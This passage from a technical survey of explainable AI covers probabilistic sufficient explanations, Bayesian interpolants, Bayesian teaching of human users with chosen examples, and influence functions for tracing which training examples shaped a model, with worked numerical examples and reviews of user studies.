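Finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the probability is easy to compute exactly, as Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel note in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025).

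One obstacle is that fixing another feature can make an explanation worse. In the majority vote with independent features, the input (1, 1, 0) also has output 1. Fixing feature 1 keeps that output with probability 0.75. If we also fix feature 3, which is 0, the output depends only on feature 2, and the probability drops to 0.5.

This causes trouble for the shortcut of starting with all the features and dropping one at a time until none can be dropped. Suppose a machine has two dials with three settings each, and it approves a job if both dials or neither are set to "high". Both are now on "high", and δ = 0.5. If we drop one dial, the machine approves only when that dial lands on "high", which has a probability of 1/3, so neither dial can be dropped alone. But if we drop both, the machine approves with probability 5/9, so the empty set qualifies. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*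 (2023) uses that name for sets from which no single feature can be dropped, and notes that the order in which a program tries the features affects the size of the result. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* shows that a program can find such sets in polynomial time for decision trees and several other families of classifiers. The resulting explanation has a valid guarantee but may be longer than necessary.

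For graphs and strings, a sufficient explanation may not exist. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that its existence depends on both the classifier and the parts of the input that an explanation may select, and that the limits also apply to probabilistic guarantees. When the input is a fixed list of features, the whole input is always a sufficient explanation. But if an explanation is a piece of text that must fix the output for every longer text containing it, no piece can explain a classifier that tests whether the number of letters is even.

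### Linear models

A linear model adds up the weights of the features that are 1 and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for these models. They describe linear models as the first class of models with such a result. The algorithm assumes that all combinations of values are equally likely.

The algorithm scores each feature by the size of its weight, with a positive sign if the feature's current value supports the output and a negative sign if it opposes it. In one example, the weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 5 and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The total is 6, so the output is 1. The scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Feature 3 has a positive score because its weight is negative and its value is 0. With nothing fixed, a random input gets the output 1 with probability 1/4. Fixing feature 1 raises this to 1/2, adding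 feature 3 raises it to 7/8, and adding feature 4 makes the output certain.

For linear models, taking the highest-scoring features first always gives the best set of each size, so the algorithm only has to find how many features it needs. It does this by binary search, estimating each probability by sampling. Sampling can't determine whether a probability reaches δ when the two are almost equal, so the algorithm shifts δ by a small random amount to make such cases unlikely. The shift would hardly matter to a bank customer, whose explanation might hold for 94.9997% of similar applicants instead of 95%.

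An explanation can be much shorter if its guarantee is only probabilistic. In another example from the paper, a model has 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. One feature has a weight of 1,000, and the others each have a weight of 1. If every feature is 1, a strict explanation needs the heavy feature and any 250 others. The heavy feature alone keeps the output the same with a probability above 0.999999, because about 500 of the other 999 features will be 1 in a random input.

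That figure depends on the assumption that each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each light feature were 1 only 20% of the time, about 200 of them would be 1, and fixing the heavy feature alone would preserve the output for fewer than one in 10,000 inputs. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists when each feature has its own probability, since their way of choosing features no longer works in that case. Their algorithm is slow in practice, and they call 500 features "already computationally expensive" at moderately strict settings.

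Koriche and colleagues instead use linear functions to explain any classifier or numerical predictor. In their example, a customer is offered a loan at 8% interest. The explanation is that a low debt ratio takes off 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. A plain set of features would include the same two facts without showing that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

The best explanation of this kind is again NP^PP-hard to find for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error, the average squared gap between the linear function and the model on random inputs near x. The error of interest is how far the model's output varies among inputs with the same weighted sum as x. For an explanation with k features, it is at most

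(1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to x. With five features, the multiplier is 32 when all inputs are equally likely and about 1.3 when σ is 3. A useful guarantee therefore covers only the neighbourhood of one input. In their experiments, these explanations had a consistently lower error of this kind than LIME's, which also failed to reproduce the model's own output at x.

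### One set of features for the whole classifier

A global explanation identifies which features determine the classifier's outputs in general, rather than a single output. It fixes some features at their values in an input x and averages, over random x, the probability that the label stays the same. For the majority vote with independent features, this average is 0.5 with no features fixed, 0.625 with one, 0.75 with two and 1 with three. Two features aren't always enough because they disagree half the time, and the third then decides the label.

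Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that adding a feature never lowers this average, although it can lower the probability for a single input. Dropping features one at a time therefore works as a shortcut. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, finding a set from which no more features can be dropped takes only polynomial time, even for a neural network. The same task for a single output is NP-hard.

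A dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs when there are many features, so an explanation fitted to it may miss combinations that matter elsewhere. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, instead assume that the features are independent and that every combination can occur. They write the classifier as a sum of terms, each of which involves only some of the features. With −1 and +1 in place of 0 and 1, the majority vote is

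f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

The average probability of the same label is then (1 + W) / 2, where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve only features in the set. For feature 1 alone, W is 1/4 and the average is 0.625, as above. The algorithm queries the classifier to find the terms with large coefficients, discards features that hardly appear in those terms, and tries every small set of the remaining features.

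This helps when features matter only in combination. In one test, a distracting feature was informative by itself, while the others were informative only when all of them were known. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. A greedy method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step, picked the distractor and stopped in 28 of the 30 runs that required at least three features.

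On nine real datasets, the new algorithm had only a small advantage over the greedy method. It found the best set of features in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy method, but the greedy method's error was never more than 0.018 above the best possible. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features on the five datasets reported in detail. The formal guarantee was also weak in these runs, because it allowed an error 0.35 above the best possible, when ignoring every feature gives an error of at most 0.5.

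A short global explanation can also leave the classifier's output uncertain. For a network trained on tic-tac-toe positions, the best three squares were the centre and two corners, but two random boards that agree on those squares still received different labels 33% of the time. Because each square is drawn independently, the random boards can include positions that no game would reach. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that drawing features independently leaves out the dependencies in real data, and they name Bayesian networks as one way to include them.

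### Filling in the missing features

Drawing realistic values for the features outside the set requires a model of the data, so developers often fill them in with a constant such as 0. In the majority vote with three 1s, filling in 0 means that one feature is not enough to fix the output, but two are. Filling in 1 makes even the empty set sufficient, because the constant alone produces the output. In an image with a black background, filling in 0 may restore the missing background, so an explanation never has to include the dark regions. The explanations that Wang and colleagues computed for 3s and 5s did include black pixels, in places where the other digit would have a stroke.

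Replacing unselected features with a constant causes a worse problem when one neural network is trained to select features and another to predict from them. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that several popular methods do this, using 0 as the constant. The first network can then signal the class through its choice of features. For example, it might select pixels on the left of the image for one class and on the right for another, so that the second network could predict the class from the positions of the zeros alone. The selected pixels would look like an explanation, although their positions merely signal the class.

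Senetaire and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills the gaps many times with random values that fit the features that were kept, and averages the predictions:

P(y | x_S) = average of P(y | x_S, filled-in values)

In one experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit and a piece of clothing side by side in random order. The label was the digit, so any pixel selected from the clothing was a mistake. When the networks could use about 10% of the pixels, multiple imputation led to fewer such mistakes than LIME, SHAP, or filling with 0. On artificial data whose features mostly lay near zero, filling with constants outside the range from −1 to 1 made the selection much worse. But for detecting smiles in photographs of faces, multiple imputation and constants did about equally well.

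These experiments trained the predicting network together with the selecting one, so they don't directly measure how constants distort the explanation of a finished classifier. But the distortion also occurs in the majority vote, which involves no training. Filling in random values can also cause it if they are drawn without regard to the features that were kept. When features 2 and 3 disagree 98% of the time, fixing feature 2 and copying the other two values from a random example gives a probability of 0.75 instead of the correct 0.51.

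### A statement between input and output

Sufficient sets relate the input to the output and leave out what happens inside the classifier. McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, adds an intermediate statement between the two. He borrows the idea from logic, where an interpolant between a premise and a conclusion is a statement that follows from the premise, implies the conclusion and uses only terms that appear in both.

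In the probabilistic version, let A be the premise, B the conclusion and V a set of variables between them. A Bayesian interpolant is a statement I about V such that

P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

For a neural network, A specifies a particular input image, B specifies the network's output, and V contains the activations of one inner layer. An interpolant might require unit 42 to be at most 0.2 and unit 76 to be at least 3.5, with 95% of the images that meet these conditions classified as a 7. An interpolant resembles a sufficient set, but it uses ranges instead of exact values, so it can also apply to other images.

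The program builds the statement from a dataset. For each unit, it considers an upper and a lower limit, each loose enough to hold for the image in question and for a chosen share of the images with the same output. It keeps the limit that best predicts the output, discards the images that violate it, and repeats the search on the rest. It stops once the combined statement predicts the output with the desired precision or reaches a maximum length.

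McMillan tried this on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.2% accuracy. At a layer with 4,732 units, the statements for ten images of a 7 needed 3.2 limits on average and had a precision of 0.982. They held for about 12% of the images that the network classified as a 7. Limits on inner units mean little to a person, so he then explained each one by limits on the small patch of pixels that feeds the unit. The resulting statements used an average of 12.4 of the 784 pixels. For a 7, they typically required a bright corner at the upper right and darkness above and to the left of the strokes.

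The pixel statements had an average precision of 0.996 on images that the program had not used, but they rarely applied. Of 1,000 statements, 51% applied to none of 40,000 such images, so their precision is unknown. A statement that applies only to its own image may be more a description of that image than a rule the network follows.

Chaining the two probabilities also requires the assumption, which McMillan calls naive, that A provides no further information about B once we know I. This assumption fails badly in ASIA. If a patient has tuberculosis, "tuberculosis or cancer" is certainly true, and 85% of patients for whom it is true have lung cancer. With α = 0.8, "tuberculosis or cancer" is a valid interpolant between tuberculosis and lung cancer, yet the probability of lung cancer given tuberculosis is only 0.055.

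The digit network can't go wrong in quite this way, because the image determines the output. But the results suggest that the pixels did not lead to the output through the inner statements. If they had, and if the errors at each step were independent, the pixel statements should have predicted the output with a precision of about 0.92, lower than that of the inner statements. Their precision was higher instead. McMillan suggests that the pixels guarantee stronger conditions at the inner layer than the ones his program produced.

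He calls an interpolant a statistical explanation, not a causal one, and accepts that its units may merely be correlated with the output. The interpolant is therefore a reliable predictor of the network's output, based on units that the computation passes through. Before calling it a reasoning step, one would also want evidence that pushing those three or four units outside their limits changes the output, and that altering the thousands of others while keeping these within their limits usually does not.

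## Explanation as the choice of examples for a learner

A sufficient set or an interpolant describes a classifier in the same way for every reader. In Bayesian teaching, the explanation depends on the reader. The method treats an explanation as data, often a few training examples, and chooses data that should lead a learner to a particular conclusion about the model. The teacher picks explanation x for the conclusion Θ with probability

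P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) × P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) × P(x′)

where the sum runs over every explanation the teacher could give. The target inference Θ is what the user should come to believe, such as the label that a network gave to an image. The explanation x can be a set of examples, part of an image or a simpler model. P_L is the learner model, which calculates how strongly the user would believe Θ after seeing x. P(x) is a prior over explanations and can favour short or simple ones.

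### Teaching a set of numbers

Suppose a learner knows that the teacher has in mind either {1, 2} or {1, 2, 3, 4}, considers the two sets equally likely, and assumes that examples are drawn at random from the true one. The numbers 1 and 2 each have a probability of 1/2 under the smaller set and 1/4 under the larger, so after seeing either one, the learner believes in the larger set with probability 1/3. Seeing 3 or 4 makes the learner certain of the larger set. If all four examples have the same prior probability, the teacher divides each of these four beliefs by their sum, 8/3, to get the probability of choosing that example to teach the larger set.

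| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's belief in the larger set | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that the teacher shows it | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

If the teacher drew an example at random from the larger set, the learner's belief in that set would average 2/3. When the teacher chooses the example, the average is 5/6. Some versions raise P_L to a power α. With α = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows the teacher comes closer to always showing the best example.

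The best examples rule out other possibilities, even if they are not typical. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) illustrates this with the concept of even numbers. The examples 2, 18 and 202 teach it well, but a learner who saw 2 three times would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2".

A learner who knows that the teacher is trying to help can infer more. In the model from *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014), a learner who sees a 1 reasons that the teacher would probably have shown 3 or 4 to teach the larger set. The teacher shows 1 with probability 1/2 for the smaller set and 1/8 for the larger, so the learner's belief in the larger set drops from 1/3 to 1/5. A teacher who anticipates this shows 1 for the larger set with probability 1/12, and after another round with probability 1/16. If the reasoning continues indefinitely, the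 teacher uses only 3 and 4 for the larger set, and a learner who sees a 1 concludes that it is the smaller set.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model on 73 students with a game in which a teacher marks points to show where a rectangle lies on a board. Among the 18 students who played the teacher, corners received 87% of the points inside the rectangle, and the band nearest the boundary received 97% of the points outside, after adjusting for area. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not.

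Yang and Shafto (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, proposed using the model to explain machine learning. The teacher searches the training data for a small subset that leads a learner to nearly the same conclusions as the full dataset. Yang and Shafto stop after one round of the reasoning, so the learner treats the examples as ordinary data, as in the table above. They also report an earlier study in which a program sorted images into categories and people had to work out the categories from a few examples. People who saw examples chosen by Bayesian teaching did better than people who saw the most probable images under each category.

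### Fitting other methods to the equation

In *Abstraction, validation, and generalization for explainable artificial intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) make the broader claim that every explanation method has a learner model, even if its designers never mention one. They describe five existing methods in these terms.

| Method | Explanation | Stand-in for the learner | How the method chooses |
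|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | A map of the important pixels in an image | The network itself | Averages many random masks |
| SHAP | A score for each feature | A linear function | Takes the only scores that satisfy its constraints |
| LIME | Weights of a linear function | The same linear function | Takes the best fit near one input |
| Soft decision tree | A tree that imitates the network | The same tree | Takes the best fit |
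| MMD-critic | Typical and untypical training images | A measure of similarity between images | Takes the best match for typical images and the worst for untypical ones |

RISE fits the equation exactly. It hides random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each mask m by the probability that the network still gives to the label:

map = Σ m × P(label | image under m) / Σ P(label | image under m)

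RISE's saliency map is the average of the masks that a Bayesian teacher would choose if the network were the learner. But a teacher would show only one of those masks, and the average may not be a good one to show. The usual reason for averaging is that an image can have many good masks. In a picture of seven goldfish, for example, each good mask reveals a different fish, while the average highlights all seven. RISE also turns hidden pixels black, so it has the same problems as other methods that fill in missing features with a constant.

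The other methods fit the equation more loosely. Only one set of scores meets SHAP's constraints, so the teacher in the equation picks it with probability 1. One could describe any method with a single answer this way by assuming a learner who accepts only that answer. Similarly, if a method minimises an error, one can define a learner whose belief in the target falls as the error rises. The equation can therefore represent almost any method, so fitting it is weak evidence that a method teaches anyone anything. MMD-critic still doesn't fully fit, because it picks its untypical images to make the learner's picture of the data as wrong as possible, and the equation would give those images the lowest probability.

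None of the stand-ins is a person, either. LIME's linear function reproduces the classifier's behaviour from its weights, but a user who sees a few highlighted words has to interpret them. Yang and colleagues concede in a footnote that displaying the words is a separate teaching problem, and they don't specify its other parts. The framework is most useful for exposing this gap, because developers who follow it state what they expect the user to infer and then test it. Yang and colleagues also hope that developers can test the parts of an explanation method separately and combine them without testing every combination, but they leave the validity of such combinations to later research.

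### Predicting a network's mistakes

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested the approach on 631 people recruited online (*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*). Each person saw 150 images and guessed which of two labels an image classifier had given each one. The researchers picked the images so that the classifier was wrong about 100 of them.

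Some participants saw four training images, two for each label. The learner model was the classifier itself, adapted to judge an image by how well it matched each pair:

P_L = fit to the pair with the classifier's label / (fit to that pair + fit to the other pair)

"Helpful" examples were those for which P_L exceeded 0.8. Some participants also saw saliency maps, made with the method that is equivalent to RISE, which highlight the pixels that most affected the classifier's output. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw both helpful examples and maps.

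| Share of the classifier's labels guessed correctly | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly expected the classifier to choose the label they would choose. The explanations made them better at spotting its mistakes but worse at recognising its correct answers. The overall gain therefore depends on the unusual mix of images. If the same rates held for a classifier that was right 90% of the time, people would correctly guess 80% of its labels without explanations and 75% with them. At these rates, explanations would improve overall accuracy in guessing labels only if the classifier were right less than about 64% of the time. They could still be worthwhile for an auditor, who may care much more about catching errors.

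The maps account for most of this pattern. Across all conditions, they made people less likely to expect the correct label, whether or not the classifier had given it. Showing examples had no significant effect overall. Among people who saw examples, helpful ones improved guesses compared with "random" ones when the classifier was right, but not significantly when it was wrong. Even this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of Bayesian teaching, because the researchers spread the "random" examples evenly from very unhelpful to very helpful, so they included many that the learner model predicted would mislead people.

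### Explaining X-rays to doctors

Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, tested Bayesian teaching on seven radiology residents and one medical student. They used it to explain AlbuNet, a network that detects pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For each X-ray, the teacher chose four training images: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a missed case. The learner model used AlbuNet's decision rule but set its thresholds from those four images alone. The teacher picked a set that led this learner to predict AlbuNet's verdict on the X-ray with near certainty.

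Participants first diagnosed an X-ray themselves, then saw the four examples and a saliency map for every image, and then predicted the network's verdict. They predicted 6 of 8 verdicts correctly on average, with a range of 5 to 7. The network was wrong on half of the X-rays, so a perfect diagnostician who assumed the network was always right would have scored 4. The participants' predictions also tracked the network's verdicts after the researchers controlled for the participants' own diagnoses.

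This result is hard to attribute to the examples because there was no baseline in which participants made predictions without an explanation. The saliency maps also showed AlbuNet's probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, and AlbuNet makes its diagnosis by applying thresholds to those probabilities. A participant who saw a large bright patch could come close to determining the diagnosis from the map.

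In two further rounds, participants saw the network's verdict and decided whether to certify the network for similar X-rays. They certified it after 46 of 64 correct verdicts and 25 of 64 wrong ones. Folke and colleagues estimate that a correct verdict multiplied the odds of certification by 5.12, with a 95% credible interval from 2.21 to 10.72. One round included the examples and the other only a map, and certification did not reliably differ between them. With only eight participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit of the examples. Participants mainly certified the network when they agreed with its verdict, and they gave agreement as a reason for 16 of the 25 mistaken certifications. Their decisions may therefore reflect their diagnostic skill more than their understanding of the network.

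### Comparing an explanation with one's own

A classifier is an odd stand-in for a person who is trying to understand that classifier. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a learner model based on psychology. Before any explanation, people expect the network to classify an image as they would. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn themselves to justify each label. With c for the label, e for the map and x for the image, their belief follows Bayes' rule:

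P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

The likelihood p(e | c, x) is λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity)), where the similarity is between the network's map and the person's own map for label c. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of highlighting and 0 if they don't overlap. The number λ determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps diverge. For two labels, the rule simplifies to a weight of evidence:

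weight of the map for label 1 over label 2 = λ × (similarity to own map for label 1 − similarity to own map for label 2)

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a network labelled an image "toaster" rather than "quill". The network's map has a similarity of 0.3 to the user's map for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill". If λ is 5, the network's map adds 5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2.5 to the log-odds of "quill", which rise from −1.39 to 1.11. The probability of "quill" rises from 0.20 to 0.75.

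To test the theory, the researchers used 89 images, 30 of which the network had classified correctly. The prior came from a control group of 41 people who guessed the network's labels without an explanation. Other people outlined the regions they thought mattered for each label, and the researchers averaged these outlines to make the "own maps". Another 46 people guessed the labels while looking at the network's saliency maps, and only λ had to be fitted to their answers.

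The control group expected the correct label 73% of the time. The saliency maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about 3 when it was right. The theory reproduced this pattern without information about which labels were wrong. The maps varied widely in quality, and 33 of the 89 made people's guesses worse.

Across images, the theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual success. This correlation was not among the preregistered tests. Like the correlations for factor arguments, it overstates the theory's success because the theory starts from the control group's answers to the same images. A better measure is the improvement from adding the map term to those answers, which lowered the mean squared error by 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The mean squared difference between the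 two groups' answers was about 0.035, so the theory accounts for roughly 40% of what the maps changed. Some of the remainder must be sampling noise, since each group had fewer than 50 people.

The theory describes an average person. The researchers left out people whose outlines differed most from the others', including 95 of the 160 who outlined the correct label. The theory also works poorly for maps that resemble neither of the user's own. If a network highlights only the background, both similarities are near zero, so the map has almost no weight and the theory predicts that the user will keep expecting the correct label. A real user might well take such a map as a sign that the network made a mistake.

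The main obstacle to practical use is that someone has to collect human outlines for every image and label. If a program could predict the outlines, developers could use the theory to discard misleading maps before users saw them.

### When the teacher misjudges the learner

Bayesian teaching can fail if the teacher's model of the learner is wrong. In the number game, the teacher assumed that the learner took examples to be random draws from the true set. Suppose the learner instead thinks that someone picks numbers from 1 to 4 at random and then states whether each is in the set. To teach {1, 2}, the teacher shows 1, 2 and 1 again, and expects the learner to assign {1, 2} a probability of 8/9. But 1 and 2 belong to both candidate sets, so this learner's probability stays at 1/2. The teacher should have stated that 3 is not in the set.

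Shafto and colleagues recommend choosing each example with probability proportional to the learner's expected belief in the right answer after seeing it, because always choosing the best example is less robust to the teacher's errors about the learner. But proportional choice can teach much less well when the teacher is right. Suppose the teacher wants to teach the set {1, 2, 3, 4} and thinks the learner's only alternative is {1, 2, 4}. The best example is then 3. If the alternative is actually {1, 2, 3}, always showing 3 leaves the learner with a belief of 0.43 in the larger set, and proportional choice raises the average to 0.54. If the teacher is right, always showing 3 gives a belief of 1, and proportional choice gives an average of only 0.68. In this example, proportional choice is better only if the teacher is wrong more than three quarters of the time.

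The image study found a mismatch of this kind. The learner model predicted how well examples helped people when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. The learner model shares the classifier's features, so images that mislead the classifier may also mislead the learner model but not a person.

People may also depart from Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes alternatives for how people revise their opinion of an AI system's accuracy. In one, they give all evidence too little weight. In another, they discount older evidence. In a third, they report a new belief only if the change required by Bayes' rule is large enough. In that third case, a weak example might not change the reported belief, although a standard learner model would predict a small change.

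Another common mismatch concerns which features a learner thinks are relevant. *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that applies a logical rule to pictures of letters. The letters may be rotated or resized, but this doesn't affect the rule. Suppose the rule is that the picture contains an A. A learner who doesn't know what matters might consider any rule that requires one or more of three conditions: that there is an A, that the letter is large and that it is upright. There are seven such rules. A large, upright A labelled "yes" fits all seven, while a small, rotated A labelled "yes" leaves only the correct one. For a learner who already knows that only the letters matter, the two pictures are equally useful.

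Håvardstun and colleagues use machine teaching, a related approach that looks for the single best set of examples instead of choosing in proportion to a probability. Machine teaching usually limits the effort involved. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), for instance, sets a fixed limit on the effort of teaching with the chosen examples. Håvardstun and colleagues balance the complexity of the examples against how well the human then predicts the network, and they assume the learner strongly prefers simple logical rules. In their studies, some participants were told the essential features, and people found the right rule more often from the chosen examples than from random ones.

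*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) says that theoretical work on machine teaching often makes "excessive assumptions" about what the teacher knows. One remedy is to let the learner reply. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), the learner sends the teacher statements about its own belief, and the teacher uses them to correct its model of the learner. The paper compares statements that summarise the learner's belief with true statements chosen to reduce the teacher's error as much as possible. In the last number example, "I think both sets are equally likely" would be a fair summary but would not correct the teacher's model. "Both of my sets contain 3" would show the teacher that 4 is the example to use.

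### Searching for the examples

A training set of 1,000 images has about 41 billion subsets of four, and one of 10,000 images has about 416 trillion. The teacher needs to know what the learner would believe after seeing each subset, which may mean retraining the learner model every time. The image study had on the order of 10^11 candidate sets for each trial, and the researchers searched about a million of them. For the X-rays, Folke and colleagues sampled 10,000 sets.

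A sampled search isn't guaranteed to find the best set of examples, but it doesn't have to if many sets are good enough. Folke and colleagues accepted any set that brought the learner model within one in a million of certainty. The search is harder when the learner has to identify a complicated rule, because few sets of examples will eliminate every alternative.

The same rule can be written in several ways, which can add to the teacher's work. "There is an A and a B" is the same rule as "it is not the case that A or B is missing", but a search over written rules may treat them as different. Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2026), in *When Redundancy Matters*, study how strongly such redundancy affects the space a teacher has to search. For programs in a language called P3, their greedy method usually found sets of examples that were smaller than the programs those examples identified,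 which is encouraging for explanation.

### Examples that persuade

Examples that teach well can be unrepresentative. Three quarters of the time, the teacher in the number game shows 3 or 4, though these make up only half of the set. Two of the four examples that the doctors saw with each X-ray were always mistakes by the network, even though its accuracy was about 90%. Anyone who took the examples as typical would have estimated an error rate of 50%. Folke and colleagues told participants which examples were mistakes, but users also need to know how the teacher selected the examples.

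The choice of target is a more serious problem. The equation favours examples that move the learner towards Θ, whether or not Θ describes the model fairly. In the image study, a search through pairs of training images could usually find sets that moved the learner model's belief anywhere between 0 and 1. For a typical image, the teacher could therefore have made a convincing case for either label using only genuine examples. The teacher was given the classifier's label and chose examples to support it, so the examples are not evidence that the classifier reached its answer by a similar comparison. They may not even be the examples that influenced the classifier most in training.

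Explanations can also change beliefs they were not meant to address. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* tested explanations of the form "the prediction would have been different if this feature had been different", using a system that predicted salaries. In two experiments, these explanations made people believe more strongly that the features affect salaries in the real world, which the system's predictions did not justify. Their beliefs about how well the features predict salary did not change in the same way. Bayesian teaching would not penalize an explanation for creating the mistaken causal belief unless someone had included that belief in the target.

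Examples leave less room for one-sided persuasion when they have to support correct predictions about many inputs. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) used chosen examples to teach online workers when to rely on a system that answers questions about passages of text. Around half of the workers taught this way correctly identified where the system tended to fail, and this improved their performance on new questions.

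## Which training examples shaped the model

The examples a Bayesian teacher shows a person may not be the ones the model learned from. Finding the training examples that shaped the model is easier if we start with a learner so simple that we can calculate every effect of its data exactly.

Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads, heads, tails, heads. The learner starts with a uniform prior, which treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives

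predicted chance of heads = (h + 1) / (n + 2)

The prediction starts at 1/2 and changes with each toss.

| Toss | Prediction afterwards | Change when the toss arrived | Effect on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 2/3 | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Heads | 3/4 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Tails | 3/5 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Heads | 2/3 | +0.07 | +0.07 |

When the tail arrived, it lowered the prediction from 3/4 to 3/5, a stepwise effect of −0.15. If we instead delete the tail from the full record, three heads remain and the prediction rises from 2/3 to 4/5, so the tail's leave-one-out effect on the finished model is −0.13. The leave-one-out effect is smaller because it measures what the tail adds to three heads rather than two, and each toss matters less when there are more tosses.

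The stepwise effect explains why the prediction dropped during training, but someone who suspects that the tail was a recording error and wants to know what deleting it would do needs the leave-one-out effect.

Like the weights of evidence in ASIA, the stepwise effects depend on the order, so the first head gets more than twice as much credit as the last. The leave-one-out effects are the same for all three heads but understate their combined effect. Deleting all three would lower the prediction by 0.33, to 1/3, although their separate effects add up to only 0.20.

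Training a neural network usually involves many passes over the data, so each example has many stepwise effects. The order of the examples can also affect the finished network. Finding the leave-one-out effects exactly would require retraining the network once for every example.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. R. Dennis Cook developed the idea for linear regression in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

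The method uses the loss ℓ, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. Training looks for the weights w* that minimise the sum of the losses. Instead of deleting an example, an influence function gives it slightly more importance in that sum and asks how some quantity φ would respond. Often φ is the loss on a test input. The formula is

influence of example i on φ = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*)

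The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ describes how the example's loss changes with each weight, and so how strongly the example pushes on the weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves around w*. Its inverse turns the push into a movement of the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter. ∇φ then turns this movement into a change in φ.

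In the coin example, suppose the only weight is the chance of heads, θ, and training finds the best-fitting value without the prior's averaging. The total loss is −3 ln θ − ln(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0.75. There the tail's gradient is 4 and the second derivative of the total loss is 21.3, so the tail's estimated influence on θ is −4 / 21.3, or −0.19. The true effect is −0.25, because without the tail the best-fitting θ is 1. The estimate is off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in the tail's importance, while deleting the tail removes a quarter of the data. With 30 heads and 10 tails, the estimate for one tail is −0.0188, close to the true effect of −0.0192.

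### Why the formula strains in deep networks

The formula needs the Hessian to have an inverse. Suppose a network has two layers of one weight each, so it multiplies its input by a and then by b. If the best fit to the data is ab = 6, then weights of 2 and 3 fit exactly as well as 1 and 6. The loss is flat along the whole curve ab = 6, so its curvature in that direction is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Deep networks have many such flat directions.

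The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers often stop before it does. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes modern networks as typically trained to weights that are "neither optimal nor stationary", where the formula is undefined.

To get a matrix that always has an inverse, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no negative curvature, and then add a small positive number to each diagonal entry, a step called damping. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses this method.

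But *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that the repaired formula gives a linear approximation to a different experiment. In this experiment, the weights start at their trained values and adjust after the importance of one example changes, with one penalty for moving the weights and another for changing the network's outputs. The model isn't retrained from scratch, so an influence score can match the result of this experiment perfectly and still disagree with the leave-one-out effect.

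### The memory-perturbation equation

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives a model's sensitivity to its training data from Bayes' rule instead of from a minimum of the loss. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by one likelihood for each example, so we can remove an example by dividing the posterior by that example's likelihood.

For some families of distributions, this division becomes a subtraction. The coin's posterior can be described by the counts of heads and tails, which start at (0, 0) for the uniform prior. Each head adds (1, 0) and each tail adds (0, 1), so the finished model has (3, 1). Subtracting the tail leaves (3, 0) and a prediction of 4/5, while subtracting all three heads leaves (0, 1) and a prediction of 1/3. Both predictions are exact. A tail always adds (0, 1), and its effect on the prediction varies only because the prediction is not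 a linear function of the two counts.

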